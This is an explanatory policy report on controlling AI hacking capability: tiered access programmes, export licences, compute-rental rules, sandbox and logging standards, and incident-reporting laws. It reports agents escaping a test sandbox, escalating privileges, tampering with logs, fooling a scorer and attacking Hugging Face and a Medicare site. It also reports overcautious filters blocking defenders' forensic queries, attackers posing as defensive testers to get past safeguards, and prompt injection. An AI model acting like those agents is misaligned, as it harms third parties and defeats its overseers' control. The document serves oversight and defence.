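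Neither kind of American rule would stop a foreign developer from publishing a model abroad. AISI and its American counterpart could test Kimi K3 before its planned open-weight release, but they had no power to block the release.

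## Limits on who may use the most capable models

A developer or a government can limit who uses a model without blocking its release. Developers mostly do this through tiered access, in which the public gets a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and vetted defenders get a less restricted one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence to share two of Anthropic's models with foreigners, and in November it restricted who may rent large amounts of computing power.

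### One model, two versions

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public can use Fable, but only vetted customers can use Mythos. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as hacking, and Anthropic relaxes some of them for vetted users.

Developers need two versions because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. A defender who wants to know whether a flaw is serious may have to write a working exploit for it, as an attacker would. An attacker can also claim to be doing defensive work. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the operators behind the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing. Tiered access avoids relying on such claims by checking who the user is before the conversation starts.

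Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to a closed list of organisations. On 7 April it gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). They were to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. It announced Fable 5, the first public version, on 9 June.

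### How defenders get in

Both companies have since started taking applications for access instead of inviting users. The table below draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and on the help pages for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme. Anthropic's programme has had three tiers since 6 October.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Identity check |
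| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Up to 75 users; proof of testing work |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Normally no relaxed safeguards on the strongest models |
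| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled research on flaws | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model |

The proof Anthropic asks for depends on the tier. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

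Approved users still face limits. Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage in all tiers. By default, it also records what users do so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, an earlier version of its programme, barred trusted users from stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without authorisation.

At most companies, approval alone also doesn't turn anything on. An OpenAI customer's administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and each request then has to turn it on. Anthropic tells companies to keep each level of access separate and give it only to the staff who need it. This applies the principle of least privilege to a model's refusals, so an agent that tidies files at a vetted bank can keep the standard safeguards.

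Both companies restrict how vetted customers can pass on their access. OpenAI bans the use of Daybreak in anything that serves outside customers and directs firms that want to offer such services to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires additional approval for each service, and currently accepts only those whose customers can't prompt the model themselves or see its raw output. Without such rules, people who haven't been vetted could get access through one careless reseller.

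The companies' discretion is harder to defend. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI weighs, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion so broad that a rejected firm would find it hard to contest the decision. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. It lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days, and opening Defense Access to individuals has answered part of the criticism. But a firm turned down for the higher tiers still has no independent body to appeal to, even though its competitors may be using the model.

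### The forensic queries that models refused

Safeguards can hinder defenders in an emergency, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse the July attack. The lawyer Bloch writes in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* that the commercial models blocked every forensic query because they treated the material as requests for help with hacking. To learn what an intruder did, an investigator has to give the model the intruder's commands and ask what they do. A filter that blocks attack commands may block these too, whoever sends them. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and analysed the evidence without an outside company's filters.

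OpenAI had turned off the cyber filters for the agents that carried out the attack, so for a while the attacker had fewer restrictions than the victim. OpenAI already had a vetted access programme, which Axios had described in June. Such a programme helps only if the victim has enrolled before the attack and the filters then allow the victim's work.

Both companies have since made this easier. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the model was available in the company's Claude Security product and would soon be in partners' defence tools. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. Its October access tiers include incident response and malware analysis under Defense Access, and OpenAI includes both under Daybreak Blue.

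A company that applies for access only once it is under attack could get it too late. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, but the July attack spread across Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that approved users may still run into refusals. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards under the Blue tier and relax them only under Red, which individuals can't apply for. One way to check is to run Hugging Face's refused queries through each tier, but neither company appears to have published such a test.

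Bloch suggests that organisations may need a trusted model of their own for emergencies, much as they keep backups. That seems sensible for a company with the staff and hardware to run one. A small firm would do better to enrol in an access programme now and test the model on old logs before an emergency.

### The licence for Mythos and Fable

The Commerce Department imposed a much cruder limit on Anthropic on 12 June, when it sent the company an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving the Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States can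 count as a "deemed export".

Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity industry, where companies were starting to use such models to find and fix flaws.

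The department then authorised releases to specific trusted partners. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for exports or transfers of the models, including deemed exports. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), which quotes the letter, reports that the restrictions lasted 18 days.

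Accounts conflict on the reason for the directive. Woodward and Rogoyski link it to what the models could do, since Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. According to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026), Anthropic said the order might come from a "misunderstanding" over security flaws in Fable 5. The department cited national security, which fits either account.

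The timing fits a problem with Fable's safeguards somewhat better. Anthropic had been discussing Mythos Preview's hacking abilities with US officials since at least April, but the department did not act until three days after the company announced a version for the public. It also dropped the requirement within three weeks, although the models were presumably still as capable. The two explanations overlap, because a flaw in Fable's safeguards is dangerous only if the underlying model can do serious harm. Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" also reflects its own judgement of how much the flaws mattered.

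Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe deployment, but wanted the process set out in statute. Nationality is a poor test of hacking risk under any process. The June requirement applied to a British hospital's security team but not to an American criminal, though in practice both lost access to the models.

### Checking who rents computers

Limits on Mythos don't affect an attacker who runs a different model on rented machines. Know-your-customer rules, which require providers to verify who is buying or using their services, are meant to make it harder to rent those machines anonymously.

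The US came closest to requiring identity checks in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify who their foreign customers are and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested on a 2021 executive order about malicious cyber activity and a 2023 order about AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, and none appears to have followed.

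The interim rule of 16 November 2026 also covers rented computing, but for a different purpose. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions on American technology. The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country.

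According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a chip supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns the customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before going ahead.

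The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule counts capacity across linked data centres and also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the size of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is:

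12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a figure of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The two figures are consistent if each of those chips is a little over twice as powerful.

Most attackers need far less hardware than the limit allows. The open-weight model Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Someone could run about 40 copies and stay under the limit. This estimate leaves out the extra memory a model needs while it runs, but doubling the hardware for each copy would still allow about 20 copies. The limit also applies only to companies tied to the listed countries, so it wouldn't affect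 a criminal with a company in Ireland.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Would it affect an attacker renting 20 chips? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal (never final) | Foreign customers of US cloud providers | Yes, if the attacker rents from a US provider and can't fake an identity |
| November 2026 interim rule | Companies tied to China and other listed countries that rent over 12 million units | No, the amount is too small |
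| AI OVERWATCH Act, as revised for the defence bill | Buyers and remote users of the most advanced chips in China | Only if the attacker is in China and needs those chips |

The AI OVERWATCH Act is one of several bills that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the updated version would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Its supporters are reacting to allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. They have good reason to close that route if they want the sales restrictions to work, but the ban isn't a measure against hackers in general.

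The interim rule may also be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The House passed that bill in January 2026.

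Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule removes an export control on the weights of some AI models, the files needed to run them. The control came from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. Even without the control, the department could presumably still send a developer another letter like the one in June.

An identity-check rule aimed at attackers would have to cover small accounts and American customers as well as foreign ones. It would burden millions of ordinary users and do little about stolen cloud accounts. In the July attack, even a perfect identity check would have identified only the Modal customer whose environment OpenAI's agents had taken over. Identity checks are more useful after an attack by someone who paid for the machines, because investigators then have a name and a payment record to follow.

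### When someone steals a vetted account

An attacker who fails the vetting for a restricted model might steal the account of someone who passed. There seems to be no public case yet of a thief using one of these programmes, but attackers already steal access to AI models, as Amazon's decoys showed. Accounts that get fewer refusals would be worth more to them.

The risk of a stolen account grows with the number of users. If, for illustration, each account had a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year, a team with all 25 Specialized Access seats would have about a 12% chance of losing at least one, and a team with all 75 Red Team seats about 31%. Real thefts often take several accounts at once, but a programme with hundreds of such teams should still expect some thefts.

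Anthropic's security requirements seem to take this into account. Organisations applying for Defense Access must replace their keys at least every seven days, but a key that leaks at a random moment would still work for three and a half days on average, far longer than the agent in the five-minute theft needed. Anthropic will therefore stop allowing long-lived keys in this tier from 15 December 2026, and recommends that programs instead get short-lived access by proving where they are running. It will also require phishing-resistant login.

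OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses, so a stolen key doesn't work from anywhere else. This restriction helps much less if the attacker controls a machine inside the vetted company, because the requests then come from an approved address with valid credentials. An attacker could also use prompt injection to hijack an agent that has the relaxed safeguards, without stealing an account.

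Monitoring is the remaining defence, and it is difficult because approved testers also routinely break into systems. The clearest warning would be an attack on a system outside the customer's authorised tests, but the AI company often can't tell who owns a target. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". That is a reasonable standard for screening users, provided the company notices misuse quickly enough to close the account.

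### What a delay of four to seven months is worth

Open-weight models let an attacker avoid vetting. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading ones were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. A rough comparison of two models also suggests a lag of about five months. Kimi K3, announced in July, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on AISI's simulated network, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

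The lag between open-weight and closed models varies by skill. On the exploit-writing test in the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for the previous best open-weight model, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Kimi K3 was much further behind the best closed models on that test than on the simulated network. Restricting closed models may therefore delay new exploits for longer than it delays attacks on poorly defended networks.

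Defenders can use the delay to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Suppose a vetted defender finds a flaw on the day it gets access. If the software's developer needs 90 days to release a fix and the owner needs another 30 to install it, the system is safe after 120 days:

time needed = time to find + time to fix + time to install

A four-month lag is just long enough for this, and a seven-month lag leaves about three months to spare. An owner who takes six months to install the fix is too late in both cases. The delay also doesn't protect keys left in public code, because attackers' agents can already find and use them.

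These limits work only if vetted defenders get the model early. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April. If open-weight models followed 4 to 7 months later, attackers would have had a comparable model between early August and early November. Security teams outside that group could first apply for a Mythos model on 6 October, six months after the launch.

While they waited, those teams benefited whenever a Glasswing partner fixed software they used, and some could use Mythos 5 through Claude Security from August. But the six-month wait left them little or none of the lead for finding flaws in their own software. If Anthropic had opened applications one month after launch, the teams would have had three to six months to look for those flaws, instead of one month at most.

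## Rules for running AI agents on cloud systems

Vetting users doesn't prevent attacks by a legitimate owner's agent. OpenAI was entitled to run the models that attacked Hugging Face, so a rule against such attacks has to cover which systems an agent can reach, which credentials it holds and who can stop it.

### What a rule could require

Isolating an agent in a sandbox, with only the outside connections it needs, protects everyone else, whatever the agent tries to do. Routes out can be hard to spot. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection but got out through a package server. OpenAI also describes an earlier escape, in May, through a service that some agents used to read web pages. Those agents found leaked Hugging Face credentials, used them to write to the site, and built a small relay there that fetched other pages for them. OpenAI has found no link between this escape and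 the July attack. A rule on isolation therefore has to cover every service the agent can use and everything the agent can make those services do.

Isolation prevents an agent from looking up documentation or installing missing software, which is why OpenAI provided the package server. A company can store approved software in advance, but an agent that needs something else gets stuck.

Giving each agent its own login lets the owner see which agent did what, and revoke one agent's access without stopping the others. OpenAI's agents shared one login, and in June they used a flaw to turn it into administrator access. Separate logins would have made the first agent to exploit the flaw easier to find, though they wouldn't have fixed the flaw itself. The drawback is mostly administrative work. A company running thousands of agents needs software to create and delete their logins, and any login the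 software misses keeps working with no one managing it.

Identity systems can have flaws too. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) describes one in Microsoft's service for managing agents' identities. A user with the agent-management role could take over other service identities, and potentially a customer's whole cloud environment. The security company Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March, and Microsoft finished fixing it by 9 April.

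Least privilege limits the damage from a mistaken or hijacked agent, but the agent stops whenever it needs access that nobody foresaw. For repetitive tasks, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering lower-risk alternatives to agents. An ordinary script might tidy a company's files well enough. In August the directorate advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve the agents' actions (Australian Signals Directorate (2026)). This is safer, but an agent saves much less time if it has to wait for approval at every step.

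The limits work best if the system that holds the data enforces them. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* gives the hypothetical example of a software vendor that organises one customer's engineering drawings and then requests one of another customer's. The file service can refuse the request without having to determine whether the vendor made a mistake, lost its credentials or was running an AI agent. An instruction in the agent's prompt can't guarantee that such a request will be blocked.

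Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a leaked one. A one-hour token would be useless to someone who found it in a project's history the next day, but a thief who found it immediately could still use it. If the token leaks at a random moment, it has at least five minutes left about 92% of the time (55 ÷ 60). Microsoft recommends going further and using managed identities, according to Infobae. The cloud platform then authenticates the application, so developers have no secret to leave in the code. Some older applications can't switch, and a long job can fail if its token doesn't renew.

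Short lifetimes also fail if an attacker can issue new credentials. Agents at OpenAI did this on 19 July with a stolen signing key.

Protection against deletion means locks and backups that the agent's own identity can't remove. These would have saved more of the victim's storage in the Storm-3168 attack, but they don't prevent theft. With them in place, an agent that tidies files could only mark files for deletion, and the company would pay to store them for another month or so.

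Logs have to be stored where the agent can't change them, because an agent with administrator rights can alter anything on its own machine. OpenAI's models sometimes tried to tamper with their message logs, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its scoring and monitoring systems used. Separate logs barely affect an agent's usefulness, but they cost money to store and need protection because they may contain passwords and customer data.

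Finally, a named person has to be able to stop the agent. The drawbacks are that false alarms interrupt useful work and someone has to be on duty at night. Even then, the person may decide not to stop it. OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the agents' activity on 27 June and let the test continue. Stopping everything can also be slow. OpenAI began halting the tests on 19 July and reported four days later that it had shut down all work with that family of research models. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

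### The two intrusions, stage by stage

The table shows how these measures might have affected the Hugging Face intrusion and the five-minute Azure theft. The effects are estimates because nobody has rerun either attack with the measures in place.

| Stage | Measure | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face:** agents swap discoveries on OpenAI's package server | Read-only access to the server | Stops the message board unless agents find a flaw that lets them write |
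| Agents reach the internet through the server | No service in the sandbox that can fetch outside material on request | Stops this route |
| Agents upload malicious datasets using leaked user credentials | Short-lived credentials | Stops the use of any that have expired |
| Agents run commands on a worker and steal its credentials | Isolated processing of uploads, with no production credentials nearby | Leaves little to steal |
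| Agents move from one worker to several clusters | Least privilege for the worker's identity | Stops or greatly slows them |
| Agents add the customer environment they hijacked at Modal to Hugging Face's VPN and copy private code | Short-lived VPN keys, with a person approving new machines | Slows them |
| OpenAI restarts the tests after finding the server compromised | A named person who must keep tests stopped until the cause is clear | Prevents the July attack, at least for a time |
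| **Azure:** an agent finds an application's secret in public code | Managed identity | Leaves no secret to find |
| The agent signs in as the application | Short-lived credential | Stops it if the credential has expired |
| The agent's requests fail, and it succeeds 28 seconds later | Automatic suspension after unusual failures | May stop it; a person would be too slow |
| The agent copies secrets from the vault | Least privilege | Stops it, or limits the theft to secrets the application needs |
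| The victim has to recover | Logs beyond the intruder's reach | Shows which secrets to replace first |

Closing OpenAI's route to the internet would have helped most, because every later stage at Hugging Face depended on that route. But a company can't know in advance which of its barriers has an undiscovered flaw, so OpenAI now argues for several independent controls. If two barriers each have a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both fail. OpenAI's barriers weren't independent, because the package server was both part of the barrier and the place where agents shared ways around it. Taking control of it therefore defeated several protections at once.

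A rule for people who run agents would not have helped in the Azure case, because the operator was a criminal and would have ignored it. Only the victim could have taken the precautions, so a useful rule also has to cover ordinary cloud accounts, whether or not their owners use AI.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package server from the environment where the agents had been running. High-risk tests are no longer allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, but they can use cached web material for specific tasks. OpenAI also requires untrusted model code to run inside virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and around the wider cluster. Other controls are meant to stop agents from changing their own network boundaries, as they did on 19 July when they created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud account that may have exposed some internal systems.

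OpenAI's monitors now read the models' reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most useful change may be that OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

An hour is far too slow for something like the Azure theft, but it would have been quick enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to spread across the company's clusters.

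Parts of the plan were unfinished when OpenAI published it in August. The company was still developing tools to halt one type of test everywhere at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert. It is also building automated tests that use its own models to look for security gaps, because a secure environment can become insecure as staff change it. OpenAI oversees this work internally, and the plan gives no regulator a role. The company has also promised internal controls under the White House accord, but no law enforces them.

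### Who has to do any of this

The EU's NIS2 Directive comes closest to a general duty. It covers 18 critical sectors, including energy, health and cloud computing, and requires "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, such as access control and backups. It has no special rules for AI agents, but a hospital that lets an agent read patient records still has to manage the risk.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products rather than the organisations that use them. The Atlantic Council (2026) explains that manufacturers of digital products will have to build in security and provide a way to report flaws, with enforcement starting in 2027. This could improve the agent software that customers install, but it wouldn't stop a customer from giving a well-made agent an administrator's login. The Atlantic Council calls the European rules untested, and the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience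 Bill, which has similar aims, was still going through Parliament in March 2026.

In the United States, CISA can issue binding operational directives to civilian federal agencies. Its June directive, announced in CISA (2026), tells them to fix the most dangerous software flaws first. ExecutiveGov lists four criteria for urgency:

- whether the affected system is publicly exposed;
- whether attackers are known to have used the flaw;
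- whether they can fully automate the attack;
- how much control they would gain.

The shortest deadline for federal agencies to patch flaws under CISA's directive is three days, according to *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days* (Toulas, 2026). Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that one reason CISA cited for the directive was AI's effect on the number of known flaws and the time available to fix them. Private companies don't have to follow the directive. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) adds that it doesn't directly bind federal contractors either, though agencies must check that their contracts allow them to comply.

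Fast patching would have helped with only part of the two intrusions. The Azure thief used a valid key, and the flaws that let OpenAI's agents onto the internet were unknown. But on 19 July agents used a published Linux flaw to take over one of OpenAI's machines, and an up-to-date system might have stopped them.

Guidance written specifically for agents is voluntary. In May, Australia and its partners recommended a distinct identity for each agent and continuous authentication, according to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* followed in September. A harness is the software that connects a model to an organisation's tools and data. Eurasia Review reports that the guidance emphasises restricted access and oversight. NIST has so far only proposed work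 on applying identity standards to agents.

None of these laws sets a minimum standard for containing a dangerous model during a test. The EU's AI Act and California's law require developers to manage serious risks, but neither specifies the kind of sandbox a developer must use when it turns off a model's safeguards to measure its hacking ability, as OpenAI did in its July tests.

The closest thing to a minimum standard is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, which is also voluntary. It covers tests in which a model has tools or network access, or runs with reduced safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials and rehearsed emergency shutdowns, and warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. It would be a sensible basis for a legal minimum. Australia is already developing national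 AI standards, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026), though the plans reported so far concern incident reports.

### Developer, customer or cloud provider

Agents make it harder to decide who should be responsible. ASIS International's *Agentic AI safety guidance* notes that agentic systems can obscure what caused an action. A sensible first step is to give each duty to whoever can carry it out.

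The developer controls how the model behaves and how it is contained during tests, and knows the most about what it can do. Microsoft's Mike Yeh told Aryan that developers should be more open about their agents' capabilities so that users understand the possible consequences. But a developer can't see every permission a customer grants, and often can't revoke them.

The customer decides whether an agent that tidies files can also read contracts. Large companies can reasonably be given most of the legal responsibility for such choices. A small firm may have no one who understands cloud permissions, and a legal duty wouldn't give it that expertise.

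Cloud providers can help many small firms at once by changing their defaults. For example, a provider could give new applications managed identities unless the customer asks for a long-lived key, or switch on deletion protection for every new storage account. Customers could still opt out. Applying these defaults to existing accounts would break some old software, so it would make sense to start with new ones.

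Only the provider can fix flaws in its own service, and customers often learn little about them. The Atlantic Council found that providers don't comprehensively disclose flaws they can fix without any action by customers. In 2024 Microsoft and Google said they would publish standard identifiers, known as CVEs, for critical flaws, but each company decides which of its flaws to disclose. Without a CVE, a flaw can't appear in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which CISA's June directive uses to set priorities. An independent US review board recommended fuller disclosure after a 2023 intrusion at Microsoft, but the government dissolved the board in early 2025.

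One of two Microsoft cases from November involved a flaw in a service that monitors companies' identity systems. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (2026) reports that the flaw was introduced on 23 July and went undetected for 109 days. Attackers used it to read configuration details and technical contacts' email addresses, but no passwords or keys. Customers had nothing to patch but needed to watch for convincing phishing emails. An administrator who received Microsoft's private notice said there was no public advisory or CVE.

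The other case was more serious because attackers stole keys and other secrets from Microsoft's Azure API Management service. Microsoft closed the flaw a day after finding it, but the stolen credentials kept working until customers replaced them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Azure API Management Flaw Let Attackers Walk Off With Stored Secrets* (2026). Microsoft said the affected customers hadn't followed its recommended set-up. But they couldn't have fixed the flaw themselves, and they needed prompt notice to know which credentials to replace. Neither account attributes the attacks to AI agents, but an agent could quickly use stolen keys like these.

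The Atlantic Council wants a government-backed system for sharing data on cloud flaws and a new review board with the power to demand evidence. The shared system would also help find flaws that occur at several providers, which no existing body checks for systematically. These proposals are mostly about disclosure, so lawmakers would still need to decide which secure defaults a provider must offer.

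### Rules that don't go out of date

An obvious objection to detailed technical rules is that they age quickly. CISA's June directive replaced two others, from 2019 and 2021. A rule can also be out of date before anyone notices. If a law in June 2026 had required dangerous models to run without a direct internet connection, OpenAI's sandbox would have complied.

Lawmakers can instead require an outcome and leave the method to technical standards, which experts can revise more often. The law might require that an agent under test be unable to reach any system its operator hasn't approved, and a standard would cover how to achieve this with current technology. NIS2's requirement of "appropriate and proportionate" measures is similar.

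Under this approach, a company can sincerely but mistakenly believe it has met a broad requirement. OpenAI, for example, thought its sandbox was secure. A law based on outcomes therefore needs a practical test in which an independent tester tries to escape the sandbox or reach forbidden data. Eurasia Review suggests a simple version for companies buying automated services. The buyer creates harmless test records, places some outside the supplier's assignment, and checks that the system refuses every request for those while still completing the authorised work. The buyer should verify the result in the service's own records rather than rely on the agent's account of what it did.

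Some requirements are stable enough to put in the law itself. Whatever future models can do, it should be possible to tell one agent's actions from another's, keep the logs out of the agents' reach and name the person who can stop each agent. Details such as how long a credential should last, or which kind of virtual machine is strong enough, belong in standards. Regulators can't rely on those standards until they exist, and NIST is still asking basic questions about agent identity.

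## Reporting duties and legal liability

On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password. It read internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

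OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, while reviewing old agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected agencies. He said the company had learned to warn people even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself.

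That last admission is the best argument for a reporting duty. The developer may be the only party with a record of what its agent did, and the victim can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. For 12 weeks, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem, though. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August, about 54 days after it happened, and the email came 29 days later. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, the warning would have come 26 days sooner, but still about eight weeks after the intrusion. To shorten the initial 54-day delay, a law would also have to make developers search their records. OpenAI says it now spends more than $500,000 a day on such a search, covering about 50 petabytes of data, and has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents.

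### What existing laws count as an incident

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

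- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

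A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The attack on Hugging Face didn't kill or injure anyone, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. Some agents tested ways of disguising their commands, and the evaluation was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But the agents meant to fool an automated scorer, and it isn't obvious that breaking out through a package server counts as a "deceptive technique". OpenAI would also have had to decide that the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A cautious company would report the episode, but a reluctant one could make a reasonable case for not reporting it.

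The result would probably be the same under New York's RAISE Act, because lawmakers amended it to follow California's definitions closely. Developers must report much sooner, though, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 was broader. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face incident would have fitted that wording much better.

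The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of four code repositories does not clearly fit any of these categories. However, the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and expressly includes cyberattacks, so a signatory would be safer treating the theft as reportable.

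The EU duty is harder to apply to the unreleased research model behind most of the agents than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

| Law | Who must be told | Deadline | Latest date for Hugging Face, if reportable | Was it reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | 4 August | Arguable, under the deception clause |
| New York (from 2027) | State office for AI oversight | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | 23 July | Arguable, for the same reason |
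| EU, with code of practice | AI Office | 5 days from learning of the model's involvement | 25 July | Probably, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol |

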